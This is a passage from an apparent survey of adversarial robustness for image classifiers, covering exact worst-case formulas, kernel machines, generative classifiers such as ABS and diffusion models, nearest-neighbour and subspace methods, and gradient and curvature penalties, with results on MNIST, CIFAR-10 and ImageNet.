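The two-layer network is the row of the table that matters most for image classification, but the claim of exactness is weaker there than in the other rows. Its worst case is the maximum of one convex function minus another. The paper counts such problems as tractable, but the usual methods for them can stop at a local solution, as expected given that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for networks this shallow. The paper describes its experiments, which include linear classifiers on ImageNet, as sanity checks. They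 give little reason to think that these formulas can match a PGD-trained deep network.

### Truncation against attacks on a few features

An l0 attacker can change at most k pixels but can change each by a lot. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the worst case for a linear classifier can again be computed exactly. The largest possible drop in the margin is the sum of the k largest single-pixel drops, where each pixel moves to whichever extreme lowers the margin more.

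If the features have no limits, changing a single one defeats any linear rule that uses it. Truncation repairs this by discarding the contributions that are most likely to be false. The classifier computes aᵢ = wᵢxᵢ for each of the d features, drops the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest. Let a₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ a₍d₎ be the contributions in order. For an example of the positive class, the lowest score an attacker can force is

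$$\sum_{i=1}^{d-2k} a_{(i)}$$

The attacker does this by replacing the k largest contributions with huge negative numbers. The truncation removes those numbers, but it also removes the k largest remaining genuine contributions. For example, suppose the contributions are −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, with k = 1. The plain sum is 8, and replacing the 3 with −100 turns it into −95. The truncated sum is 6 before the attack and 3 after it, so it stays positive and the answer doesn't change.

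The protection requires one sort per score and d > 2k. It also requires different features, because spreading the decision over many weak features works well against an l0 attacker but poorly against an l-infinity attacker. In the Gaussian example with ε = 0.3, the best l-infinity rule uses only the strong feature, so an attacker who can set that feature to any value always defeats it. A truncated sum of the 25 weak features with k = 1 has an accuracy of about 84% on clean data and about 59% when the attacker controls any one of them.

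Truncation is harder to use in image networks. A 3 × 3 convolutional filter on a greyscale image has only nine inputs, so it can tolerate at most four false ones. The 12-pixel attack that Schott and colleagues ran against a rounding network could change all nine. A first layer that reads the whole image at once avoids this problem, but its outputs can still shift by the amount in the formula, and the formula doesn't cover how that shift affects later layers.

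### Kernel machines

A kernel machine classifies an image by comparing it with the training images:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

The kernel K measures how similar two images are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The machine is nonlinear in the pixels but linear in a much larger set of features φ(x), chosen so that φ(x)·φ(x′) = K(x, x′).

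It is tempting to apply the dual-norm formula to these features. The difficulty, as *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (2021) explains, is that the neat ball of permitted images takes an irregular shape in feature space, which rules out a simple formula. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, change the attacker instead. Theirs can move φ(x) in any direction by a distance of up to δ. For the squared loss, the inner maximum is then exact:

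$$\max_{\|d\|\le\delta}\big(y-f\cdot(\phi(x)+d)\big)^2=\big(|y-f(x)|+\delta\|f\|\big)^2$$

Here ‖f‖ is the length of the machine's weight vector in feature space. The algorithm minimises the sum of these losses by repeatedly solving a standard weighted regression and updating the weights. An example with error e gets the weight 1 + δ‖f‖/|e|, so the examples that are already fitted well get the largest weights. Each round takes time proportional to n³, and a few rounds are usually enough. Storing all the similarities between CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 20 gigabytes, which is manageable, but ImageNet would need thousands of gigabytes.

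The result also limits the damage from changes to the pixels, provided that they move φ(x) by no more than δ. For the Gaussian kernel, the squared distance between two images in feature space is 2 − 2K(x, x′), so the guarantee covers every change with

$$\|x-x'\|_2\le\sqrt{\frac1\gamma\log\frac{2}{2-\delta^2}}$$

With γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, for example, this radius is about 1.63. (Ribeiro and colleagues print δ rather than δ² in their table, which overstates the radius when δ is below 1.)

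This is an l2 ball, which fits the usual l-infinity budgets poorly. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the corners of the permitted region lie at an l2 distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 from the original image. A ball of that radius also contains images in which 70 pixels have gone from black to white, enough to draw a new stroke, so no good digit classifier should give the same answer throughout it. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding radius is 1.74, three and a half times the standard l2 budget. The feature-space attacker can also reach points that correspond to no image. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier bound of this kind as often over-conservative.

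Ribeiro and colleagues show that a default perturbation budget δ, which shrinks as the training set grows, gives good predictions on clean data without tuning. A defender with a fixed threat model can't shrink δ this way.

Yadav and colleagues keep the attacker in pixel space and replace f near each training image with a linear approximation, which adds ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ to that image's loss. The resulting problem is convex with two classes and the logistic loss, but not with more than two classes, and it no longer gives the exact worst case at larger ε. It is also much bigger, because the solution needs one coefficient per training image and another for every pixel of every training image, or about 47 million for a training set the size of MNIST's.

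More surprisingly, they report that ordinary kernel machines are already robust. On KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters in MNIST's format, they tested several models at ε = 40/255:

| Model | Adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, logistic loss | no | 73.4% |
| Gaussian kernel, hinge loss | no | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel, squared loss | no | 12.5% |
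| LeNet, a small convolutional network | yes | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network | yes | 20.1% |

If the top result holds, an ordinary convex fit beats adversarial training by 45 points on this dataset. That gap may be inflated, because the attacks, PGD and APGD-CE, both used the cross-entropy loss and so can overstate the robustness of a very confident model. The two other machines with the same kernel did far worse, which suggests that the difference lies in how the logistic machine responds to these attacks or in how it was tuned. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, did not reveal masking in it, but the full AutoAttack would be a better test. The networks in the FashionMNIST comparison trained at a budget of only 8/255. If the KMNIST networks did too, the test budget was five times their training budget.

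Kernel machines have a smaller advantage on photographs. In four of five randomly chosen pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, they beat fully connected networks by up to four points. LeNet matched kernel machines under l2 attacks and was more robust under l-infinity attacks, although Yadav and colleagues also describe kernel machines as consistently more robust on CIFAR-10. These were two-class problems, and the results don't suggest that a kernel machine could approach a PGD-trained deep network on all ten classes.

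### Networks with one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer and a single output computes

$$\hat y=\sum_{j=1}^m \alpha_j\max(0,\ u_j\cdot x)$$

Each hidden unit is on for some training images and off for others. Training is non-convex because changing the weights uⱼ can switch a unit on or off. But a finite training set allows only finitely many on-off patterns, and a unit with a fixed pattern is linear on the training images. A solver can therefore give every possible pattern its own weights, require those weights to produce that pattern, and choose the best combination. This problem is convex, and its minimum equals that of the original problem if the network is wide enough, for which n + 1 hidden units always suffice with n training images.

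Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, adapt this result, due to Pilanci and Ergen, to adversarial training. They add the requirement that no unit may switch on or off anywhere in the permitted region around any training image. For weights v and image x, this means

$$|v\cdot x|\ \ge\ \epsilon\|v\|_1$$

with the sign of v·x set by the pattern. The network is then linear across each region, and the dual-norm formula applies again. If s is the combined weight vector of the units that are on for an image, the image's worst hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y(s·x) + ε‖s‖₁).

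The solver can't return a network whose units switch on or off inside a permitted region, even if that network would be more robust. So the convex problem, which is exact for standard training, gives only an upper bound on the best achievable worst-case loss in adversarial training. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) shows that the gap between the bound and the best loss closes as ε approaches 0. At larger ε, or with more training images, fewer units can have boundaries that avoid every region. Units that are on for all the images still can, but a network made only of those units is a linear classifier on the training data.

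The number of patterns is the main computational obstacle. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, the upper bound on this number has more than 5,000 digits. Bai and colleagues sample patterns at random. They prove that after (n + 1)/(ψξ) − 1 samples, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the chance that one more random pattern would lower the training loss is at most ψ. Setting ψ and ξ to 0.1 requires about five million patterns for CIFAR-10, with some 30 billion weights. In practice they use far fewer patterns and find that the training loss is still low. The theorem doesn't guarantee a near-optimal solution, because one more random pattern can be unlikely to help even when the current solution is far from the best.

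They report noticeably better robustness than with FGSM or PGD training, but for networks with one hidden layer on two-class and regression problems. These experiments are a fair test of the optimiser, but they don't show that the method can replace PGD training for deep networks on ten classes.

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, keep the PGD attack and try to guarantee that it succeeds. The usual training loss is an upper bound on the error, so an attack can raise it without causing a mistake. They have the attack maximise a lower bound on the error instead, and prove that PGD then converges for networks with one hidden layer. Their guarantee for training as a whole assumes that a linear classifier can separate the data, so it doesn't cover the problems where a hidden layer is most needed.

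### Why exactness doesn't carry over to deep networks

At the usual perturbation budgets, many units in a deep network switch on or off within the permitted region, so adding the linear formula to the loss gives only an approximate gradient penalty.

Working out an exact range for each unit and passing it to the next layer doesn't solve the problem, because different units may reach their extremes under different changes to the input. Suppose one pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two hidden units copy it, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0, but treating the two ranges as independent gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can build up with more layers.

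The formula is easy to apply to just the last layer of a deep network, since that layer is linear. Doing so protects against small changes in the features that the earlier layers produce. But a small change in the pixels can change those features a lot, so this works only if something else has already made the features robust.

Solving the min-max problem exactly gives only the best classifier in the chosen model class. Suppose images have one pixel. Half are in class A, with value 0.5, and the rest are in class B, split equally between values 0 and 1. A linear classifier has a single threshold, so even the best one gets only 75% right, with or without an attack at ε = 0.1. A network with two hidden units can compute |x − 0.5| and predict B when it exceeds 0.25, which classifies every image correctly under every permitted change. Training a flexible network against an approximate attack can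 therefore give a more robust classifier than solving the problem exactly for a less flexible model.

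## Building a classifier from a model of the data

A generative classifier learns a model of the images in each class, then gives a new image the most probable label. Training only fits these models to the data, so it needs no attacks. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given an image x is proportional to p(x|y)p(y), where p(x|y) is the likelihood of x under the model of class y and p(y) is how common the class is. If both are exactly right, no other classifier has higher clean accuracy. Whether the classifier is also robust depends on how the classes lie relative to one another.

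Suppose the images of each class lie close to a surface in pixel space, with the same small amount of random noise around every surface. The likeliest class is then, to a good approximation, the one with the nearest surface. Let d_y be the l2 distance from an image to its own class's surface, and d_c the distance to the nearest other surface. A change δ alters each distance by at most its own length, so the label can't change as long as

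$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{d_c-d_y}{2}$$

A digit at distance 1 from its own class's surface and 5 from the nearest surface of another class is safe against every l2 change shorter than 2. This guarantee fails if the noise differs between classes or if the learnt surfaces are wrong. It is also weak against l-infinity attacks, because small changes to many pixels add up to a large l2 distance.

### Analysis by synthesis on MNIST

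Schott and colleagues tested rounding mainly to compare it with a generative classifier of their own, called analysis by synthesis (ABS). They trained one variational autoencoder per digit. This kind of network learns a generator G that turns a short code z, here eight numbers, into an image. The score of class c for an image x is

$$\ell_c(x)=\max_z\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2-K(z)\Big]$$

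up to a constant. The first term measures how closely the generator can reproduce the image, and K(z) is a penalty for unusual codes. During training, a second network proposes the code. An attacker could fool that network, so at test time ABS searches for the code directly. For each class it tries 8,000 random codes, picks the best and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. The class with the highest score wins.

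A variant, Binary ABS, rounds the pixels of the test image first and multiplies each class's score by a constant between 0.96 and 1.06.

The scores change gradually with the image, which gives a lower bound on robustness. Ignoring the code penalty, this is the same (d_c − d_y)/2 bound as above, with the generators' outputs as the surfaces. The average guaranteed l2 radius on the MNIST test set was 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method that used adversarial training. Under the l-infinity norm, the median guaranteed radius was only 0.06. These figures assume that the search finds the closest image each generator can produce, which is plausible with eight-number codes but unproven.

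Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each image and kept the smallest successful change, which gives an upper bound on robustness. The table gives accuracy within each perturbation budget and, in brackets, the median size of these smallest changes.

| Model | Clean | l-infinity, 0.3 | l2, 1.5 | l0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9) |
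| Rounding network | 98.5% | 64% (0.34) | 3% (0.9) | 38% (11) |
| PGD-trained network | 98.8% | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% (0.23) | 80% (2.3) | 78% (22) |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% (0.44) | 39% (1.3) | 82% (36) |

PGD training protected the network against the attack it had trained on but made it less accurate than an ordinary network when the attacker could change a few pixels freely. ABS did far better under l2 and l0 attacks without training on either. Its accuracy was only 8% under l-infinity attacks, probably because it uses Euclidean distance. Binary ABS rounds the pixels, which removes most of the attacker's change but halves the l2 robustness. At an l-infinity budget of 0.3, it is still 11 points less accurate than PGD training, but the median change needed to fool it is larger, so it would be more accurate at a slightly larger budget.

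### How far to trust the ABS results

ABS is hard to attack because its score depends on a search, which has no simple gradient. Schott and colleagues estimated gradients by changing one pixel at a time, so each attack step took hundreds of complete searches. They also designed an attack for ABS that repeatedly moves the image 1% of the way towards the best reconstruction from a wrong class. ABS kept 85% accuracy under this attack at the l2 budget, but 83% under two general-purpose attacks, so the specially designed attack was probably a poor fit for ABS by the standard of Tramèr and colleagues.

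The l0 result is also suspiciously good. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read an MNIST digit differently, yet the attacks needed a median of 36 pixels to fool Binary ABS. Either the attacks missed smaller changes that would have worked, or the classifier still predicts the original digit when people would read a different one.

Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-Based Defenses and Beyond*, found a better way to obtain gradients. Each step in the search for the code depends on the image, so they work backwards through the steps to calculate how the final code, and therefore the score, changes with each pixel. They report that their attack breaks ABS more effectively than BPDA does, so the ABS row in the table is probably too high.

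Binary ABS is difficult to compare with adversarial training against several norms at once. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, a network trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together kept 62.7% accuracy under l-infinity PGD, below Binary ABS's 77%. But the paper reports the ABS figures as upper bounds because they are based on estimated gradients.

### When the best classifier is itself vulnerable

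A perfect model of the data does not guarantee a robust classifier. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, prove that the optimal classifier is robust when the classes are well separated and have the same small variance around their surfaces, but vulnerable when one class hardly varies in a direction where the other varies freely.

For example, suppose a feature averages 0 in both classes, with standard deviation 0.01 in class A and 1 in class B. Values near 0 favour A, but values beyond about 0.03 favour B, because A almost never produces them. Even if the rest of the image favours A by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, an attacker can make B the likelier class by moving this one feature by only 0.145. Switching to B is optimal on natural data because an A image with that value practically never occurs, but the same fact makes the classifier easy to attack.

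To see which case applies to trained networks, Richardson and Weiss built datasets for which they could compute the optimal rule. They fitted a mixture of many flat Gaussians to the real images in each class and drew new images from the mixtures. This gave 12 two-class problems with faces and three with digits. One version of each dataset had equal variance around the surfaces, and another had an added component with much larger variance.

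On the male/female face task, an attacker needed an average l2 change of 3.3 to fool the optimal rule in the equal-variance version, and changes of that size visibly altered the face. In the unequal-variance version, the attacker needed only 0.9, a change that is almost invisible.

They then trained ordinary classifiers on the equal-variance data, where a robust and accurate rule exists. Convolutional networks learnt a vulnerable rule on all 15 datasets. For the task of recognising a smile, the average change needed was:

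| Classifier | Average l2 change |
|---|---|
| Optimal rule | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

More layers, more filters and up to a million training images did not make the networks noticeably more robust. A shortage of data therefore can't fully explain their lack of robustness here, especially since the kernel machine learnt a much more robust rule from the same images. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, produced a robust network at only one setting, and that network had significantly lower clean accuracy than the kernel machine.

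The pattern held on real photographs, in five face tasks and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but on clean CIFAR-10 images the kernel machines were on average 7% less accurate than the networks. The evidence for their robustness comes from l2 attacks, none as varied as AutoAttack, and Gaussian kernels can mask gradients. In their favour, the attacks that did fool them changed the images visibly. Richardson and Weiss suggest looking for ways to regularise networks so that they learn the robust rule, rather than returning to kernel machines.

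A model can also be almost perfect and still ruin a robust problem. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, construct a case with two classes in a high-dimensional space. The numbers here are chosen for illustration, with 3,072 dimensions:

- In class A, 99.9% of images lie in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.01, and the rest lie in the ball inside it.
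- In class B, nearly all images lie between radius 2 and radius 3, but one in a million lies in the inner ball.
- The learnt model of B is exact, while the learnt model of A spreads its images evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.01.

The best rule assigns everything up to radius 1.01 to class A, and it is robust. The learnt model looks almost as good, because in 3,072 dimensions the thin shell between radius 1 and 1.01 contains practically all of the ball's volume. But under the model, the probability of landing in the inner ball is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for A, compared with one in a million for B, so an attacker can get nearly any A image labelled B by moving it inwards by 0.01. Rejecting unlikely images wouldn't help, because the model assigns a higher likelihood to the attacked image than to the original.

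### Data near low-dimensional subspaces

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale images to lie within a ball of radius 1 and consider l2 attacks of size ε. If a classifier is robust on most images of a class, those images must lie at least ε inside the region where it predicts that class. In n dimensions, this inner part has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume. For MNIST's 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁻³⁶, so most of the class must lie in a tiny part of the space.

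Such concentration is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient, since two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class concentrates on its own small set and few images of one class lie within 2ε of another class's set. The proof doesn't give a practical way to learn that classifier from data.

They can construct one when each class lies near a low-dimensional flat subspace. The classifier tries to express a test image x as a combination of a few training images s₁ to s_M. In the dual form of this problem, it looks for the vector d that solves

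$$\max_d\ x\cdot d-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|d\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to } |s_i\cdot d|\le 1 \text{ for every } i$$

The constraints define a many-sided solid, and the solution is the point of that solid closest to λx. The classifier takes a vote over the labels of the training images whose constraints hold with equality at this point. The certificate is the set of test images that project onto the same face of the solid, which all get the same label because the vote uses the same training images.

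In a two-pixel example with λ = 2, the training set has one image from class A, (1, 0), and one from class B, (0, 1). The solid is the square with sides at ±1. A test image (0.9, 0.1) becomes (1.8, 0.2), whose closest point in the square is (1, 0.2). Only the constraint for the A image holds with equality there, so the label is A. The label is also A for any other image whose first pixel value is above 0.5 and whose second is between −0.5 and 0.5. An attacker can therefore increase the test image's first value without limit and the label stays A, as long as the second value rises by less than 0.4. A certificate of this shape can cover much larger changes than a ball in some directions and smaller ones in others.

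On MNIST, Pal and colleagues compared their subspace classifier with randomised smoothing, which certifies a ball around each image by classifying many noisy copies. They scaled each image to l2 length 1. The share of images that smoothing could certify fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, at a radius of about 0.06. They then attacked the smoothed network using only changes that the subspace classifier's certificates covered, and the network's accuracy fell below 10% at a radius of about 0.4. The subspace classifier still gave correct answers at that radius.

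That comparison favours the subspace classifier, because it can't fail on changes within its own certificates. It shows that the two methods protect against different changes. Pal and colleagues also searched for changes that smoothing covers and their method does not, and then smoothed their own classifier to combine the two. The theory assumes clean training images that lie exactly on the subspaces, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets may not have this structure.

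*Reverse Engineering $\ell_p$ attacks* (2022) uses a related idea, representing an attacked image as a combination of training images and known attacks. Its MNIST classifier was only 94% accurate on clean images but held up much better than neural networks as attacks became stronger. The paper presents the method mainly as a way to identify the type of attack.

### Nearest neighbours and the rates proved in 2026

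The simplest model of a class is its list of training images. The distance argument applies directly to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test image the label of the closest training image. If that image is at distance a and the nearest one with a different label is at distance b, no l2 change shorter than (b − a)/2 can alter the answer.

The weakness is that one mislabelled or unusual training image can bring b close to a for every image near it. Adversarial pruning removes training images until any two with different labels are at least 2r apart, where r is the attacker's budget. Each remaining training image is then safe against changes smaller than r, but new test images may not be. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) cites a proof that nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers with pruning approach the best robust accuracy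 as the training set grows.

On MNIST, the unpruned nearest-neighbour classifier of Schott and colleagues had 96.9% clean accuracy. Under attack, its accuracy was 53% at an l2 budget of 1.5, higher than the PGD-trained network's 35%, but its accuracy was only 22% at an l-infinity budget of 0.3.

Proofs about unlimited data leave open how much data is enough. Zhang, Peng and Yang answer this for two classes and an l2 attacker with budget r. They measure the error under attack in excess of the lowest possible error without one. Let β describe how smoothly the class probabilities change across the input space and α how rarely inputs are ambiguous. If the inputs have d dimensions and equal smoothness in each, the best achievable excess on the hardest problems of this kind is, up to a constant,

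$$n^{-\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\beta+d}}+\psi(r)$$

The term in n comes from having only n training examples. The term ψ(r) comes from the attack and remains even if the distribution is known exactly. It is proportional to r when αβ is greater than 1, and to a fractional power of r when αβ is less than 1.

With α = β = 1, the data term is n^(−2/(d+2)). Halving it takes 32 times as many examples for eight inputs and about 10¹¹⁸ times as many for MNIST's 784 pixels. A method for images therefore has to exploit structure beyond smoothness, such as the low-dimensional surfaces that ABS and the subspace classifier assume.

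Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that the rate is achievable with a classifier that divides the input space into cells and fits a polynomial in each. They don't prove it for nearest neighbours. Even cutting each of MNIST's 784 dimensions in half would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, so the classifier isn't a practical defence for images. The theory does suggest smoothing more as the attacker gets stronger, which is practical. With β = 1, the cells should be at least about √r wide.

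### From digits to photographs

The direct extension of ABS fails before any attack. In a preliminary experiment, Schott and colleagues got only 54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Fetaya and colleagues explain part of the difficulty. Training for likelihood rewards a model for describing every detail of an image, and the label accounts for almost none of that description. Specifying one of ten classes takes at most 3.3 bits, while their models needed roughly 3.5 bits for each of the thousands of numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. A model trained this way classified only 56.8% of test images correctly. Adding a classification loss raised accuracy to 83.2% but made the likelihoods slightly worse.

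These models were not robust either, even when they could reject images with low likelihood. Fetaya and colleagues used a gradient-free attack that starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the original. On CIFAR-10, it fooled both the classifier and the detector on every image within an l2 distance of 33/255, about a quarter of the usual limit. On MNIST, it never succeeded within a distance of 1.5. But a simpler version that wasn't designed to evade the detector still did so on 36% to 43% of MNIST images, so the MNIST result looks better partly because the first attack missed adversarial images that exist.

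They suspected that the problem came from how the models treated blended images. The models correctly assigned a low likelihood to an image halfway between two digits, but they assigned a higher likelihood to an image halfway between two photographs than to either photograph, which left the attacker an easy path between classes.

Diffusion models solved this problem but did not make the classifier robust. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by gradually removing the noise, and it can compute an image's likelihood by solving a differential equation. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, trained one such model on CIFAR-10 with the label as an extra input. They then gave each image whichever of the ten labels made its likelihood highest. Clean accuracy was 95.04%, close to the 95.42% of an ordinary network, and blended images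 now had lower likelihoods than real ones.

PGD nevertheless fooled the classifier on all 216 images they tested, both at 8/255 and at an l2 budget of 0.5. The best adversarially trained network of the time kept 66.56% and 82.32% at these budgets. (The paper's table prints those two figures the other way round, but 82.32% at 8/255 would beat even the leading model of 2024.)

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that ABS works on MNIST because Euclidean distance is a useful measure of similarity between digits but not between photographs. They also mention that robustness may require short codes like those of ABS, whereas their model's codes are as large as the images. Neither explanation has direct experimental support. The result also covers only one model, which computes likelihoods by solving an equation, so it doesn't rule out diffusion classifiers that score images in another way.

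A generative model can instead clean the image before an ordinary network classifies it. Diffusion purification adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's change, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Earlier defences, including PixelDefend, cleaned images with other generative models. Schott and colleagues say these failed because many adversarial examples already look like normal images, so cleaning doesn't change them, and because the classifier is as vulnerable as before.

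Diffusion purification is especially hard to test because the attacker has to compute gradients through every cleaning step and average them over several random draws. With 100 cleaning steps and 20 draws, each PGD step requires 2,000 forward and backward passes through the diffusion model, which gives evaluators an incentive to take shortcuts. Given the inflated scores that *Auto-ART* describes, a claimed accuracy deserves little weight unless the attack went through the whole purification process.

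### The computation needed for each test image

These methods avoid attacks during training, but most of them need much more computation every time they classify an image.

| Classifier | Work per test image |
|---|---|
| PGD-trained network | one forward pass |
| Nearest neighbour, all of MNIST | 60,000 distances |
| ABS | 80,000 generated images to compare, then 500 gradient steps |
| Subspace classifier | an optimisation problem with a constraint for every stored training image |
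| Diffusion classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues | ten differential equations, each with many network passes |
| Diffusion purification with 100 steps | 101 forward passes |

We can estimate how many images ABS can classify before it uses more computation than it saves by avoiding PGD training. PGD training with 40 steps adds 40 passes per training image, or 2.4 million passes for one epoch over MNIST's 60,000 images. ABS takes 500 gradient steps per test image, so it reaches that total after 4,800 test images, or after 480,000 if PGD training took 100 epochs. The estimate ignores differences in network size and leaves out the 80,000 generated images, which a user could compute once and store if the random codes stay fixed. ABS still clearly saves computation only when it classifies relatively few images.

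Slow classifiers are also harder to test for robustness. For the diffusion classifier, one forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a V100 graphics processor, so the test covered only 216 images. At that speed, a 20-step attack takes 30 hours, and the 100 steps standard in AutoAttack's gradient attacks would take more than six days.

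## Limiting how fast a network's output changes

Generative classifiers avoid attacks in training but shift most of the computation to each test image. Another approach keeps an ordinary deep network and limits how quickly its output can change around an image. If the scores change slowly enough, no permitted perturbation can alter the label. Limiting the slope only at the training images takes little extra computation but guarantees nothing about nearby points. Limiting it everywhere makes robustness provable, though usually for much smaller perturbations than PGD training targets.

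### Penalising the slope at each image

The first-order expansion behind FGSM puts the worst loss within an l-infinity budget at about L + ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A gradient penalty uses this approximation as the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\|_1\Big]$$

Computing the objective requires no attack, but the penalty consists of derivatives, which the trainer must differentiate again to update θ. One update works as follows.

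1. Run the network forward on x and backward to the pixels, which gives g, and keep a record of both computations.
2. Let s = sign(g) and compute s·g, which equals ‖g‖₁.
3. Differentiate L + λε(s·g) with respect to θ, going back through the forward and the backward computation, and update θ.

This procedure, called double backpropagation, does not require forming the full matrix of second derivatives. Counting forward and backward passes separately, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, find that an update takes two passes in ordinary training, five with a gradient penalty and eight in PGD training with three steps. Training on a one-step attack, the simplest kind, would take four, so a gradient penalty needs more computation than that.

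The two methods are closely related. The slope in direction s is approximately (L(x + hs) − L(x))/h for a small step h. This approximation avoids a second differentiation. With h = ε and λ = 1, the objective becomes L(x + εs), the loss on the FGSM image.

### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

Earlier researchers had found gradient penalties much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried them again on a Swin Transformer, a modern image network built on attention. They started with a pretrained network and trained it for 100 epochs, weighting the loss by 0.8 and the penalty by 1.2. This ratio gives λ = 1.5, so the objective approximates the worst loss within a perturbation budget of 6/255, rather than the 4/255 used in testing.

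| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty achieved 92% of PGD training's robust accuracy in 63% of the time per batch. Increasing the penalty's weight raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The near-tie at the two smaller budgets makes the penalty look slightly better than it is, because PGD training used attacks of 4/255.

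A method that shrinks gradients could easily mask them, so the evaluation has to check for masking. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient attacks made them only 0.02% more successful. The network kept 63.59% accuracy on adversarial images generated from the PGD-trained network and 54% under a direct PGD attack, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the perturbation budget grew. It is also fully differentiable and has no randomness, so AutoAttack should be a fair test.

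The choice of activation function largely explains why earlier attempts failed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, with the usual ReLU activation max(0, z) and with two smooth alternatives:

| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | PGD training, clean | PGD training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
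| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when the unit switches on, and is constant on either side. Differentiating that slope gives zero almost everywhere, so the trainer gets no warning that a unit is about to switch. This misleads the defender in the same way that rounding misleads an attacker. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) has since examined how the curvature of the activation function affects robustness. The optimiser also matters, because even smooth networks collapsed without an adaptive optimiser and a small learning rate at the start.

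On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small ResNet with the penalty scored 77.74% on clean images and 39.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for three-step PGD training. The penalty's advantage on clean images is doubtful because that PGD-trained network was unusually inaccurate on them. *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning* (Hou, Torkamani and colleagues, 2024) reports 80.90% and 42.14% for a PGD-trained network of similar size.

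The direction of the gradient also affects robustness. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to concentrate its gradients on the edges of objects in the picture, without constraining the gradients' size. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, well below the penalty's result but far above the 0% of ordinary training.

### Curvature and local linearity

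A gradient penalty controls the slope only at the image itself. Suppose that moving one pixel by δ changes the loss by

$$g\,\delta+\tfrac12 h\,\delta^2$$

with slope g = 0.1 and curvature h = 40. At ε = 0.1 the first-order formula predicts a rise of 0.01, but the loss actually rises by 0.21. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the loss flat at the image and steep a short distance away.

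The ImageNet networks show a mild form of this. At the test images, the penalised network and the PGD-trained network had the same average l2 gradient norm of 0.31. Along the path towards an adversarial image, the gradient and the curvature grew faster in the penalised network, and its loss ended higher. This probably explains much of the 4.5-point gap between them.

A curvature penalty compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short step away, in some direction z:

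$$\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2$$

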